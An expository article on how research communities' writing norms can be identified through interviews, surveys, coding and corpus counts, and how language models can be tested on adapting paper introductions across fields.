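# Discovering the Writing Norms of Research Communities and Testing Language Models Against Them

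## What are the writing norms of a research community?

A writing norm is a shared expectation about how people should write a certain kind of text. Researchers have many expectations of one another's papers, including where the main result belongs, which terms need a definition, and what sort of evidence is persuasive. Author guidelines cover few of these norms, and newcomers mostly learn them by reading and imitating papers and by having their own rejected. Linguists and teachers of writing have studied these norms for decades. Computer scientists began studying them more recently, because researchers now use language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it) when writing papers.

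Take an invented case. A team has gathered 4,000 letters that nineteenth-century emigrants sent home, and has found that the writers name their home village half as often once they have been away for five years. For readers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, the introduction might begin:

> Place names in historical letters remain hard for named entity recognition. We release 4,000 emigrant letters with labelled place names and train a tagger that reaches an F1 of 0.91. We use the tagger to show that emigrants' mentions of their home village fall by half after five years abroad.

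For readers in literary studies, the same team might write:

> In March 1851 Anna Lund asked her sister whether anyone had mended the well. She did not name the village again. In 4,000 emigrant letters, the home village appears half as often after five years abroad, although critics have long read such letters as expressions of homesickness. We counted using a program that marks place names and checked its output by hand.

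The NLP version opens with a technical problem and emphasizes the dataset and the tagger, since its reviewers probably count those as contributions. It doesn't explain "named entity recognition" or "F1", a standard accuracy score. The literary version opens with one woman and a well, mentions the tagger only as a remark about method, and contrasts the result with what critics have believed. Both versions report the same letters, the same halving and the same five years. If the literary version had said that emigrants forgot their homes, it would have reported a different finding.

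The passages are made up, but the contrast between them follows what researchers who publish in several fields told Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025). Their study, *Research Borderlands*, examines how writing differs between fields and how well language models handle the differences.

### Norms, rules, regularities and habits

A research community, such as NLP or literary studies, is a group of researchers who write for one another. It usually spans universities and countries, and one person may belong to several communities. Bhatt and colleagues call a research community's norms, values and expectations its "research culture", so its writing norms are the part of that culture visible in its texts.

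Page limits are similar to norms, but they are written down, and organisers can reject papers that exceed them. Papers at many NLP conferences run to eight or nine pages, while papers at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, run to 14. How many of those pages to spend on earlier work is a norm that authors can't look up. Rules and norms still overlap, and Bhatt and colleagues list length among the norms that vary. One of their interviewees suspected that the two-column page keeps paragraphs short in computing, because a long paragraph can fill a whole column and look odd. If so, a layout rule has created an expectation about paragraph length that could well outlast the layout.

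A statistical regularity is a pattern that holds in most of a field's texts, whether or not anyone cares about it. Suppose sentences average 22 words in one field and 24 in another. That difference could show up in any large sample even if no reviewer had ever objected to a sentence for being two words too long. A community may also react sharply to a word that outsiders use and insiders avoid, but a count of the insiders' papers will show only that the word is rare. Counting can establish that a pattern exists, but calling it a norm also requires some sign that people expect it, such as a complaint when it is missing.

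Personal habit is harder to rule out, since anyone who explains a choice may be describing only a private taste. In *The Discourse-Based Interview*, Odell, Goswami and Herrington (1983) asked people who write at work to explain choices in their own documents. They granted that any single answer might mislead. But the answers of workers in one kind of job formed patterns that differed from those in other jobs, which persuaded the researchers that they were hearing more than individual whims. The inference is reasonable, but people with the same job might also give similar answers because they face the same readers and deadlines and arrived separately at the same solution.

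### Can a discipline have a culture?

Researchers studying academic writing first used "culture" to refer to nations and languages. *Academic Writing and Culture* (Siepmann, 2006) reviews this older work. In 1966 Robert Kaplan compared paragraphs by writers from different language backgrounds, and described the English paragraph as mostly linear and the French one as more tolerant of digression. In the 1980s Michael Clyne compared linguistics and sociology texts by English and German speakers. The German-educated writers digressed more readily from the main argument and were less likely to define technical terms. Siepmann relates such differences to schooling. French students practise a strictly planned essay for exams, and British students read essays aloud to a tutor. German students, until recently, were not systematically taught composition, because their universities assumed they would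 absorb the academic style from the scholars they read.

Critics of this evidence complained that Clyne did not reveal which texts he had used and that he defined digression too loosely for anyone else to test. Henry Widdowson had already raised a more basic objection in 1979. He argued that scientists everywhere share concepts and procedures, so science is a "secondary cultural system" whose conventions do not depend on the language a scientist writes in. Siepmann thinks this may hold for physics and chemistry but not in general, since social psychology and sports science have kept their national patterns. Discipline matters on either view, because either the conventions belong to science itself or the influence of nationality depends on the field.

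According to Kruse (2025) in *Assessing Local Writing Cultures*, "writing culture" used to mean the practices of a nation or language, but researchers now prefer to apply the term to universities, disciplines or degree programmes. The change followed a 1999 proposal by the applied linguist Adrian Holliday to study "small cultures", meaning any group that shows cohesive behaviour. Holliday objected that talk of national cultures produces stereotypes, which people then take for facts of nature. The idea came to him on a curriculum project in India. Holliday (2026) explains in *From small cultures to the varicultural flow* that the conflicts there were between particular academic and project cultures inside the Indian establishment, not between a British and an Indian culture.

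Kruse defines a writing culture as a relatively stable pattern of practices, genres and attitudes towards writing that has emerged in some geographical, institutional or functional context and may change through contact with other writing cultures. This definition can apply to both nations and disciplines. He wants to explain such patterns by how people train, examine and select their successors, and by the careers open to them. Disciplines also do these things, which is the best reason for applying the term to them as well as to nations. National patterns still matter, however. An earlier project of Kruse's found that writing in the French-, German- and Italian-speaking parts of Switzerland followed one national pattern instead of dividing by language.

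Holliday's account of small cultures seems to cover research fields, even though some are tiny and their members drift in and out, hold several allegiances and share no childhood or territory. In *The grammar of culture*, a chapter of his textbook, he writes that two people in some form of relationship can make a small culture. In *What is a small culture?*, he gives the example of a shop. Employees and customers come and go, they disagree about where the shop's boundaries lie, and the staff go home to other values in the evening, yet the shop's ways last long enough for people to recognise them.

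This reply works, but if two people can have a culture, then calling NLP a culture is a very weak claim, and researchers still have to show that people in NLP write differently from people in a neighboring field. They may differ less than they suppose. Kruse's questionnaire at one German university found marked differences between the humanities and the sciences, but also a stable set of assumptions about academic writing that students and staff in all the disciplines accepted. Holliday also warns against speaking too easily of cultures, "whether large or small", as separate units that can be compared. Anyone who compares research communities treats them as such units, at least for the length of the study.

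Some such simplification is hard to avoid because nobody can observe a culture directly. Studies instead use an observable label, such as nationality, language or field, as a proxy for the culture. How well a proxy works depends on the task. Nationality may help us predict how a person greets a stranger but tell us almost nothing about where that person puts the results in a paper on speech recognition. Bhatt and colleagues chose their proxy by asking researchers to name, in their own words, the communities between which they had adapted papers. Only 11 respondents named conferences or other venues. The others named fields, so the study uses fields. This choice follows how researchers describe themselves, but a label such as "NLP" still covers people with quite different tastes.

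### Knowledge that writers cannot easily state

An experienced author can often feel that a draft is wrong for its readers before being able to say why. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, called knowledge of this kind tacit: people use it in practice without having put it into words. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," wrote Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, and his standard example was the cyclist. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, spells out what a cyclist does to stay upright. A rider who tips by an angle α must steer a curve towards that side, and the radius r of the curve should be proportional to the square of the speed v divided by the angle:

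r ∝ v²/α

Cyclists follow this relation without having heard of it, and a beginner who memorizes it will still fall off. Similarly, we can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but any description we gave of it would fit many other people.

Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A pianist attends to the music while relying on finger movements, and may be unable to play if she starts to concentrate on her fingers. Similarly, a writer attends to the argument while relying on a sense of how papers in the field are usually written. Some of this sense may still be made explicit. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and that knowledge becomes less tacit when we turn our attention to its particulars. But he thought such analysis is always incomplete, because a person can learn every part of a skill and still be unable to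 combine them.

How much an interview can reveal about writing norms depends on what kind of tacit knowledge they are. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides Polanyi's notion of tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if asked; somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle; collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by living in that society. Many writing norms seem relational. Even if no one has written down that an NLP introduction should end with a list of contributions, an author who has written 20 of them could tell a student so. A sense of which words will sound dated to reviewers this year is probably closer to collective knowledge, so an author's explanation of it may be partly guesswork. One researcher whom Bhatt and colleagues interviewed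 said that because nobody states the norms, one can only speculate from what one observes. Odell and colleagues conceded that some tacit knowledge is out of reach, but held that writers can still report what they know about their readers and their situation.

### What it means for a model to adapt a text

Researchers often need to rewrite a paper for a new readership, for instance after one conference has rejected it and another seems a better fit. Bhatt and colleagues devised a test in which a language model does this on a smaller scale. The model receives the introduction of a published paper and a request to adapt it for another research community. The original introduction was written for the source community, and the new version is for the target community.

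To succeed, the model has to produce what the target readers expect, change whatever marks the text as foreign to them, and keep the findings the same. With the emigrant letters, it would have to move the tagger out of the first lines and explain F1 or drop it. Literary readers might also like the introduction to open on a single letter, but the NLP version does not quote one, and knowing the norms would not supply it. A human author could go back to the archive for a letter, but a model that made up Anna Lund to please these readers would be fabricating evidence.

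Cultural competence, applied to a language model, means being able to write in a way that fits the norms of a given community. The term comes from research on how people deal with others of a different background, where scholars had long disagreed about its meaning. Darla Deardorff, who works on international education, tried to settle the matter by asking 20 specialists to propose and rate definitions in successive rounds until at least 80% of them agreed on the key points (Deardorff, 2006, *A model of intercultural competence*). In her *Intercultural Competence Model* (2006), the outward sign of competence is "behaving and communicating effectively and appropriately" to achieve one's goals to some degree.

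Speakers know whether they were effective, that is, whether they got what they wanted, but other people have to judge whether they behaved appropriately. Deardorff (2014), in *Some Thoughts on Assessing Intercultural Competence*, complained that most of the more than 140 existing tests rely on self-report and so measure only half of intercultural competence. Bhatt and colleagues cite Deardorff and translate her idea, "loosely" in their own word, as a model's ability to adhere to a set of cultural norms. Adherence covers much of what she means by appropriate, but it leaves out effectiveness. The rewritten introduction could follow every convention of its field and still fail to win over a sceptical reviewer.

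Assessing even the narrower ability takes work. Researchers must first ask members of a community to describe what they expect of a text. For each reported expectation, they then need a measure that a computer can calculate across thousands of papers. To test a model, they have it rewrite introductions for a target community and check whether the rewrites score closer than the originals to papers by the community's own members.

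## How can interviews and surveys bring out norms that writers do not state?

When asked for the writing rules of their field, researchers often give advice that would suit any field, such as "be clear" or "support your claims", and they may not follow it themselves. In *Self-Contradiction in Faculty's Talk about Writing*, Olinger studied eight academic writers, from undergraduates to professors. For seven of them, she found mismatches between what they said about writing and the texts they discussed.

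Dan Simons, a psychologist, had written an eight-page guide that includes 31 "common mistakes and pet peeves". In it he advised authors to show that a result is interesting instead of saying so, and he told Olinger that this rule, "show, don't tell", held for every kind of writing. Yet in a blog post about one of his own articles, he wrote that he had discovered "something interesting" and called a figure "eye opening". Jing Jing Chang, a film scholar, admired a graduate student whose ideas flowed without what she called "arbitrary" transition phrases, but Olinger found "however", "therefore" and "also" in one section of the student's seminar paper.

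Both answered sincerely, but people asked to generalise about writing without a text in front of them most easily recall the rules they learned at school. Olinger adds that familiar rules feel safe, especially to someone like Chang, who needed publications to get tenure and was unsure of her own writing. It is also hard to notice a norm that everyone around you follows. An NLP researcher who has read only NLP papers has had little reason to wonder why the introductions in those papers list contributions.

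### Offering the writer a different wording

The discourse-based interview, which Odell and colleagues described in 1983, replaces the general question with many small ones about a particular text. The researcher collects a range of texts that one person has written for work and looks for anything the writer does in more than one way. For example, a manager might begin some letters with the recipient's first name and others with the surname. The researcher then marks the places in one of the texts where such a choice arises and adds the alternatives the writer has used elsewhere. In the interview, the writer says whether each alternative would be acceptable in this text, and why.

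The interviewer takes the alternatives from the writer's own work because rejecting a wording the writer would never use would reveal very little. Odell later told Baird and Dilger (2022), in *Essential Allies in the Construction of Knowledge*, that without this focus on writers' own choices the researchers would just be "playing English teachers". He and his co-authors hoped that a familiar phrase in the wrong place would jar the writer into noticing a choice that had felt automatic.

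Their main example is a September 1979 letter in which a product manager, J. F. Moon, tells Ronald Bunch that he has been chosen as the company's sales representative in Florida. The interview with Moon, which covered five choices, was part of a project by David Lauerman and colleagues at Canisius College, who were designing a writing course for business students.

| Choice in the letter | Alternatives | Moon's answer |
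|---|---|---|
| "Dear Ron" | "Dear Mr. Bunch" | He kept "Dear Ron". They had talked many times, and he did not want to sound stiff. |
| A reference to their earlier conversations | Leave it out | He kept it. Bunch had pursued him for the account, and a subtle reminder might make Bunch work harder. |
| The start date and the 5% commission | Leave them out | He kept them. Bunch might be used to a different arrangement. |
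| "Please sign" | "You must sign" or "It is imperative that you sign" | He rejected "imperative". A professional knows that a contract needs a signature, and the word would make Moon himself nervous. |
| "I am looking forward to" a long relationship | "We are" or "Amalgamated Products is" | He preferred "we". With "I", Bunch would seem to be dealing with Moon and not with the company. |

Moon began his last answer with the slogan that business letters should avoid too much "I, I, I". If a researcher had asked him for the rules of business writing, he would probably have stopped there. With the letter in front of him, he went on to explain that "I" would be presumptuous because he was writing on the company's behalf.

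Only some of these answers point to norms. The reminder about past conversations depends on the history between two men, and nobody expects to find one in business letters generally. The answer about "imperative" is closer to a norm, since it concerns what one professional may leave unsaid to another, but the researcher would have to offer other managers the same choice to find out whether it is one. The strength of a refusal also helps to identify norms. Dixie Goswami, who helped develop the method, told Baird and Dilger that writers who don't care which wording you use are probably doing perfunctory writing, whereas one who says "never in a million years" has shown you something that matters. A strong refusal could still come from personal taste, but indifference is fairly good evidence that no norm is involved.

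Even a trivial choice can be worth asking about. An administrator in a welfare agency signed her letters and memos in four ways: M. Smith, Margaret Smith, Meg Smith and Meg. She refused to put her first name on a letter for a permanent file, because she wanted later readers to see a supervisor's decision without knowing whether a man or a woman had made it. She was happy to sign as Margaret on a memo that only shared information. Few women held high posts in the agency, and she sometimes felt that readers took her writing more seriously when they couldn't tell her sex.

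Odell now thinks he stopped questioning her too early and should have asked more about how she saw herself in that agency. He also regrets not asking more of a history professor who rejected an alternative because he wanted to display his learning. Odell didn't ask why, or what displaying it would involve, so he missed what he now calls the man's "whole conception of himself and his discipline", which is what someone studying research communities would want to learn.

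An alternative is to have people think aloud while they write. Odell and colleagues tried this with four welfare workers, including the administrator with the four signatures. She spent several minutes on how to tell supervisors, without upsetting them, that their staff were filling in a form wrongly. She then signed the memo "M. Smith" without comment. Two caseworkers thought aloud over six reports and never mentioned the kinds of choices that every writer in their unit was making. People comment on what they find difficult, and they have no difficulty with a convention they follow every week. Thinking aloud therefore works well for studying hard decisions but poorly for finding norms.

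### How far to trust the answers

In 1979 M. A. Atlas reviewed common methods of studying writing and concluded that interviews are only as good as people's knowledge of themselves. He called them "weak evidence, suggestive but not conclusive". Odell and colleagues agree with him when the aim is to reconstruct what a writer was thinking, because memory simplifies the experience. But they wanted to learn what writers know about their readers and their workplace, and they cite research suggesting that people can report such socially learned knowledge reliably. For example, Moon may not have thought about formality when he wrote "Dear Ron", but he knew that he and Bunch had spoken many times.

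This reply works better for facts than for motives. We can't tell from the interview whether Moon put in the reminder to spur Bunch on or thought of that purpose only when the interviewer asked.

Another worry is that interviewers shape what writers say by choosing what to ask about. Odell and colleagues admit that they can't fully remove this problem. They considered letting writers choose the features to discuss, but writers can't point to choices they don't notice making. Instead, they ask about many features, ask as neutrally as possible, and choose different features for different kinds of text. They also point out that their interviewees rarely recited rules about good writing.

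The patterns by job persuaded the researchers that they were hearing more than whims. Those patterns are weaker evidence that the interviews didn't steer the answers, because the researchers didn't ask everyone the same things. Administrators wrote letters and memos, so the researchers asked them about greetings and signatures. Caseworkers mostly wrote reports on meetings with clients, so they were asked whether to call a client by first name, by surname or just "client", and whether to mention their own actions in the meeting. The different questions alone would have produced some difference between the two groups' answers. A comparison between research communities has the same weakness unless the interviewer offers both communities at least some identical choices.

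Interviewers can also change the writing they study. In their introduction to a 2022 journal issue on the method, Baird and Dilger report that John Gallagher interviewed people about their online writing and found that they sometimes edited their texts afterwards because they preferred the alternatives he offered.

In Olinger's interviews, Simons and Chang changed their accounts when she confronted them with a mismatch. She showed Simons the two passages from his blog. He first said that blogs are more personal than articles, then that he had wanted to flag what readers should notice, and then that he edits his posts less. Finally he cited the journalists' principle of giving the main point in the opening paragraph, although the passages came from the fourth and sixth paragraphs. The meaning of "telling" also changed, from calling a result interesting to giving away the solution of a mystery.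 When Olinger pointed out the student's transition words to Chang, she suggested that they must not have been very noticeable, and he agreed. He then said that he didn't keep repeating the same word, and later that he did use such language but "embedded" it. Olinger afterwards found a passage in which he signposted his argument in just the way he had said he avoided.

Olinger concludes that belief in universal rules of good writing is less firm than it sounds. She follows the sociologists Jonathan Potter and Michael Mulkay, who found that asking people to clear up a contradiction tends to produce more contradictions, and who therefore analyse the variation instead. She looks closely at only two professors and chose excerpts in which they were explaining contradictions, so we can't infer from the interviews how often explanations shift like this.

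It generally seems wise to rely more on what writers accept or refuse than on the reasons they give. While defending his blog, Simons remarked that he would never write "I discovered something" in a journal article, and that authors don't discuss the process of discovery there. This is much more specific than "show, don't tell", and anyone can check it against psychology journal articles. The reasons he gave for the blog post deserve less trust, because they changed within a few minutes.

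### Variants of the interview

Baird and Dilger count more than 100 dissertations and 250 journal articles that cite the 1983 chapter, and many of these studies adapt the procedure to their own problems.

Intelligence analysts, for example, can't show outsiders their reports, so Reid, Kampe and Vogel (2022), in *Tech Trajectories*, asked about a different tool instead of different wording. In the summer of 2016 they interviewed 12 intelligence practitioners about Journaling, a prototype program that would record which documents an analyst opened, attach them to a project, and let colleagues see the record. The interviewers asked how Journaling would fit into or disrupt the way people worked. An earlier program that only logged what analysts did on their laptops had failed, partly because the logs left out what the analysts were trying to do.

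An analyst whom the researchers call Debi noticed that the program stored web addresses and asked for full citations, preferably in the style psychologists use. A colleague replied that the agency's own format was closer to the Chicago style, common among historians. Joan, a former manager, wanted to decide who could see her notes while she was "still trying to figure this out", because someone might take a dataset out of context. Researchers can learn from answers like these what a community expects about sources, drafts and an author's responsibility, but not how its texts are worded. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that they had no texts to connect the answers to. The questions were also hypothetical, since many of the analysts had only watched a demonstration.

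Reid and colleagues also doubt that such interviews, with either tools or texts, reach the deepest kind of tacit knowledge. They think the interviews mostly bring out what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. This limitation matters less for writing norms, since many of them seem to be relational.

In *Dynamic Transfer in First-Year Writing and "Writing in the Disciplines" Settings*, Hayes, Ferris and Whithaus let students choose which passages of their own writing to discuss. They interviewed 14 students at the University of California, Davis, for 30 to 45 minutes each, with the students' texts open on a computer. The students highlighted passages that showed, for example, awareness of audience or suitable evidence, and explained their choices, while software recorded the screen and the conversation. Letting students pick the passages reduces one way the interviewer can steer them.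 It also shows what a person understands by "audience", which could well differ between an engineer and a historian. But the categories came from the writing programme's five learning objectives, so students have no prompt to highlight anything else their community cares about. They will still pass over choices that feel automatic.

*Untold Pushbacks* (Rosas, 2026) gives more attention to the writer's life by combining the discourse-based interview with phenomenological interviewing, in which people describe an experience as they lived through it. It illustrates its four-part protocol with case studies of two Black and Latinx writers. Goswami has similarly argued that an interview about textual choices is incomplete until the writers have told their own story. Such a protocol suits questions like the one Odell missed about Margaret Smith, where the choice of signature depended on what the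 writer had been through. Two case studies can't show what a community expects, though they may show how its norms burden some of its members.

Another option is to compare two versions of one text. Anne Herrington, who co-wrote the 1983 chapter, now counts drafts and revisions as suitable material, since both versions belong to the writer's repertoire. The comparison is especially useful when someone has rewritten a paper for a different field, as the researchers interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues had done. The topic and findings stay roughly the same, so many of the differences will be due to the change of readers. The writer also doesn't have to imagine whether an alternative like "Dear Mr. Bunch" would have been acceptable, because both versions exist.

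A change may still have come from a co-author's insistence or a shorter page limit at the second venue, so the interviewer has to ask about each change. Odell and colleagues also had reservations about relying on revisions, because writers use tacit knowledge in the sentences they don't have to revise too. Comparing two versions of a paper won't reveal a norm that both communities share, but that hardly matters to someone who wants to know how the communities differ. The comparison is therefore the best of these variants for that purpose.

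### What a questionnaire adds and misses

Interviews with 12 people can't show how many others in their field would agree with them, but a survey might. Kruse surveyed students and staff at the University of Constance in Germany, which then had about 12,000 students and grouped its departments into sciences, humanities, and a third section for politics, economics and law. He used the European Writing Survey, a questionnaire that an international group had developed for comparing universities. It has parallel versions for students and staff, so he could compare their answers. Among other things, respondents rated how important each of 12 qualities was for good writing, on a five-point scale with "average importance" in the middle.

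All students and staff received the questionnaire and two reminders. About 8% of the students and 13% of the staff returned it. Kruse left out law, which has its own kinds of writing, and analysed answers from 438 undergraduates and 144 staff.

The three groups of staff differed little on five qualities. Around 90% or more rated objectivity, the use of sources, a clear thematic structure, accurate terminology and supporting evidence as important, and the students broadly agreed. Staff differed more on critical thinking, which 98% of humanities staff rated as important, 15 to 20 percentage points more than in the other two groups. "Convincing arguments" were important to 96% of humanities staff and 82% of science staff. Simple language was important to about 30 percentage points more of the scientists than of the other staff. When Kruse asked what mattered in student papers, 77% of humanities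 staff but only 35% of science staff chose supporting one's own point of view.

Students put more weight than their teachers did on avoiding the word "I", which only slightly more than 30% of the staff thought important. Many students seem to have been following a rule that most of their teachers didn't hold, which helps explain where slogans come from.

With so few replies, people who care about writing may be over-represented in these numbers. The groups were also small, with 46 scientists, 61 people from the humanities and 37 from politics and economics. For instance, elegant language was important to 38% of the humanities group and 26% of the scientists. That is about 23 people compared with 12, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Kruse ran no significance tests because, he argued, five-point ratings don't support means and standard deviations, but he could still have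 tested the percentages. The gaps of 30 or 40 points are more convincing.

A more serious problem is that the five most popular items are the sort of thing people say when asked for the rules. A historian and a physicist can both tick "clear thematic structure" and still find each other's introductions badly organised. Kruse could not say why the scientists valued critical thinking less. He suggests that they might understand the phrase differently or have a different idea of what knowledge is. An interviewer could have asked them. The survey was also about undergraduate writing, so there was no reason to ask where a research paper should state its contribution.

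Researchers can use a survey to find out how many people share an expectation that has already come up in interviews, but a survey can't reveal one that its designers haven't thought of. The questions would have to be as concrete as the alternatives in Moon's letter. For example, "Would you object to an introduction that does not list its contributions?" would separate NLP from literary studies much better than a question about structure.

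### From transcripts to themes

To find patterns in interviews, researchers code the transcripts, which means attaching a short label to each passage that bears on their question. Suppose a literary scholar says, "I want to see the poem before I hear the theory." One researcher might label this "quotation comes first", and another "distrust of theory". The first label stays close to what the scholar said, while the second is a guess at an attitude. The scholar might love theory but want it later in the paper.

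Charles Darwin University (2020), in its guidance on coding, advises researchers to record whether each code represents the participant's perspective or the researcher's interpretation. The code "feeling hopeless", for example, may summarise what a participant said or what the researcher inferred from it. In a study of norms, this record separates what community members say they expect from what an outsider thinks they expect.

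Researchers then group the codes into themes. "Quotation comes first" and "no results in the opening paragraph" might both belong to a theme about letting readers discover the argument. Oregon State University's *Advanced Codes and Coding* warns beginners not to stop at the codes, which are only the start of the analysis. *Building the Thematic Structure in Qualitative Research* points out that in many published studies, researchers say little about how they got from codes to themes. This is a weakness because another team might group the same codes differently, and readers could not tell which grouping was better.

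Some researchers choose their categories before they read the transcripts, and others derive them from the reading. Goswami credits Odell with insisting that every category in their work should come from the transcripts. Hayes and colleagues combined the two approaches when they coded the 37 texts that their students had supplied. They started from the five learning objectives, then added and refined categories over several joint sessions before dividing up the remaining texts. For the interviews, a team member who had neither conducted the interview nor coded that student's text reviewed each recording, and so had fewer expectations to confirm.

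A second coder serves a similar purpose. When two people label the same passages separately, their disagreements show where a code is vague or depends on one person's reading. Teams often report how far they agreed, but the raw percentage can mislead when a code is rare. Suppose two coders each apply "quotation comes first" to 10 passages out of 100, and only five of those passages are the same. They agree on 90 passages out of 100, mostly because both left 85 of them unlabelled. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

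κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. This reflects the coders' agreement better than the raw 90% does, because they matched on only half of the passages that each had picked. Even a high kappa shows only that the coders read the passages alike. If both come from NLP, they may misunderstand a literary scholar in the same way.

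For that reason, some researchers take their findings back to the participants, which is called a member check. After interviewing the method's three authors, Baird and Dilger sent them a draft and invited corrections and cuts. They accepted most of the requests, and in a few cases argued for keeping a passage until both sides agreed on a wording. This kind of check is good at catching misquotations and missing context.

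A participant's response is less decisive when they reject the interpretation. Olinger describes how Laura Wilder spent a semester watching a literature professor, given the pseudonym Gregg, teach. Wilder found that he favoured certain moves typical of literary analysis, such as looking for a paradox or for a reality behind appearances. Gregg read a draft of her analysis and agreed that he used these moves, but he denied that they belonged to his discipline. He saw them as good critical thinking that students could use anywhere. Gregg was well placed to confirm how he argued, but Wilder would have had to look at what people in other fields write to know whether they argue the same way.

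## Which norms differ between research communities?

In *Disciplines and Discourses*, the applied linguist Ken Hyland compared fields, which Wilder's study did not do. He analyzed 240 research articles from eight disciplines, about 1.4 million words, and interviewed researchers in those disciplines.

For *Stance and engagement*, Hyland (2005) took three papers from each of ten leading journals in each discipline he studied and searched them for 320 words and phrases that writers use to show their attitude or address the reader. Because a word like "we" can mean the authors alone or the authors and their readers, he read every hit in its sentence. A colleague independently checked a sample. He also interviewed experienced researchers about their own writing and other people's.

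### Counting words and asking insiders

The table shows how often five of these features occur per 1,000 words. Hedges are words such as "perhaps" and "might" that show the writer is not fully committed to a claim. Self-mention covers "I", "my" and the "we" that refers only to the authors, while reader address is mostly the "we" that includes the reader. Directives tell readers to do something, such as consider a case or look at a table.

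| Discipline | Hedges | Self-mention | Reader address | Questions | Directives | Average article (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 18.5 | 5.7 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 7,000 |
| Sociology | 14.7 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 7,500 |
| Applied linguistics | 18.0 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 7,000 |
| Marketing | 20.0 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 7,200 |
| Physics | 9.6 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 3,200 |
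| Biology | 13.6 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4,800 |
| Mechanical engineering | 8.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 3,800 |
| Electronic engineering | 9.6 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 3,600 |

Writers in all four humanities and social science fields hedge more than writers in any of the sciences, at roughly 18 hedges per 1,000 words against 10. Hyland's explanation is that sociologists or marketing scholars control fewer variables than physicists, get more varied results and share fewer grounds for accepting a claim. They can't count on agreement, so they word their claims cautiously and leave readers room to object. But the divide isn't sharp, because sociology's hedging rate is closer to biology's than to marketing's.

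One sociologist whom Hyland interviewed liked "tough minded verbs like 'think'" and said that nobody knows the work of people who sit in the middle and write "suggest". But in *Corpora and written academic English* (2015), Hyland takes the linguist John Swales's frequent "I think" as a sign of tentativeness. If sociologists read "I think" as a firm commitment, counting it as a hedge will make their writing seem more cautious than it is.

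Fields differ in how often writers mention themselves per article, but much of the gap comes from article length. Hyland reports an average of 38 self-mentions per article in the humanities and social sciences and 17 in science and engineering, but the articles in the first group are also nearly twice as long. Per 1,000 words, physicists mention themselves as often as marketing scholars do and more often than sociologists. Hyland (2008), in *Persuasion, Interaction and the Construction of Knowledge*, quotes a physics article that opens with "our attempt" to make entropy accessible to students. A biologist told Hyland that a paper is stronger without "we did this" and "we think that", because it shouldn't matter who did the work, while a philosopher said that "I" shows colleagues where you stand.

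The biologist's reason may well hold for mechanical engineering, which has the lowest rate, but it doesn't fit physics. The count also combines "I" and "we", so a philosopher who takes a position and a team of physicists who report what they measured get the same score, although only the philosopher is doing what the interviewees describe.

Interviews and counts fit together best for questions. Philosophers ask about ten per article and electronic engineers almost none. Over 80% of the questions in the collection are rhetorical, and the writer often answers them immediately. A mechanical engineer told Hyland that questions seem "rather intrusive" and "too personal", and an electronic engineer thought colleagues would find them irrelevant and probably condescending. A philosopher said that in philosophy "that's all there are, questions", and used them to show readers a shared way of thinking.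 The counts alone could mean that engineers have less occasion to ask questions, but the engineers' objections suggest that they expect writers to avoid them, so it is reasonable to call this avoidance a norm.

An interview can also make a writer notice a habit. Another mechanical engineer, when asked about the "we" that includes readers, said, "I've never thought of it as a strategy", and then supposed it was a way of leading readers along.

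Research communities differ more clearly in what they use directives for than in how often they use them. Hyland says that directives are more frequent in science and engineering, but the averages are close, at about 2.1 per 1,000 words there and 1.9 in the humanities and social sciences, and philosophers use more than physicists. In the humanities and social sciences, most directives send the reader to a table or another publication. Directives that tell readers how to reason, such as "Consider a sequence of batches", appear mainly in the sciences. In interviews, an engineer was happy with anything that saved time in getting to the findings, while an applied linguist reported choosing gentler forms so as not to "bang them over the head with an argument".

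According to Hyland, research articles average 6.9 citations per 1,000 words, while university textbooks, which present statements as settled facts, average 1.7. Citations are about twice as frequent in the humanities and social sciences as in the sciences. Scientists need fewer because their readers often work on the same problems and know the earlier papers. Where the literature is more scattered and readers' backgrounds vary, authors have to establish common ground themselves, and they do much of this by citing.

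### What university staff say they expect

For *Faculty Expectations for Expert vs. Upper-Level Undergraduate Academic Writing*, Russell (2026) interviewed 47 members of staff in 19 departments at one American university. She asked them what makes good writing in their discipline, what journal editors expect, and how much of this they themselves expect from undergraduates.

Many of them said they cite partly to satisfy reviewers. A professor of German studies said her footnotes were mostly a way to "show that I know where all this is coming from". A politics professor said journals that reject her papers often want her to place herself more firmly in the debates they consider relevant. Other reasons for citing depended more on the field. A philosopher used earlier scholarship as a "foil" for a new argument, whereas a health and exercise scientist cited earlier studies to show that a finding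 "is not isolated".

The fields also differ in what an article is built around. Many of the scientists make their figures first, then write the text around them. A biologist said, "The bulk of the paper's really in the figures." A historian said, "I don't have spreadsheets." Historical evidence tends to be what somebody said or did and how others reacted. Articles in the sciences and most social sciences move from introduction to methods, results and discussion, so readers can jump to the part they want. Humanities articles often have no headings, so writers rely on transitions to guide the reader.

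Some close colleagues disagreed with each other. One politics professor loved the four-part order because it organised her research, while another hated it because it tends to make his qualitative work look less legitimate. An art historian said that prestigious journals expect jargon, and an economist valued it for saving words, but a communication professor called it a "disease". Russell spoke to one to six people per department, too few to separate a field's norms from the volunteers' own tastes.

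Nearly everyone wanted writing to be clear, but they meant different things by "clear", a difference that Kruse's questionnaire could not have detected. For psychologists and chemists, clear writing was short and precise. An economist wanted it to be concise and also repetitive, and a communication professor thought it also needed "an elegance".

Nesi and Gardner, in *Variation in disciplinary culture*, found a similar mixture in 55 interviews about student writing, which covered 20 departments at three British universities. Tutors in most subjects praised clear argument and good structure. The differences came out when they talked about particular assignments:

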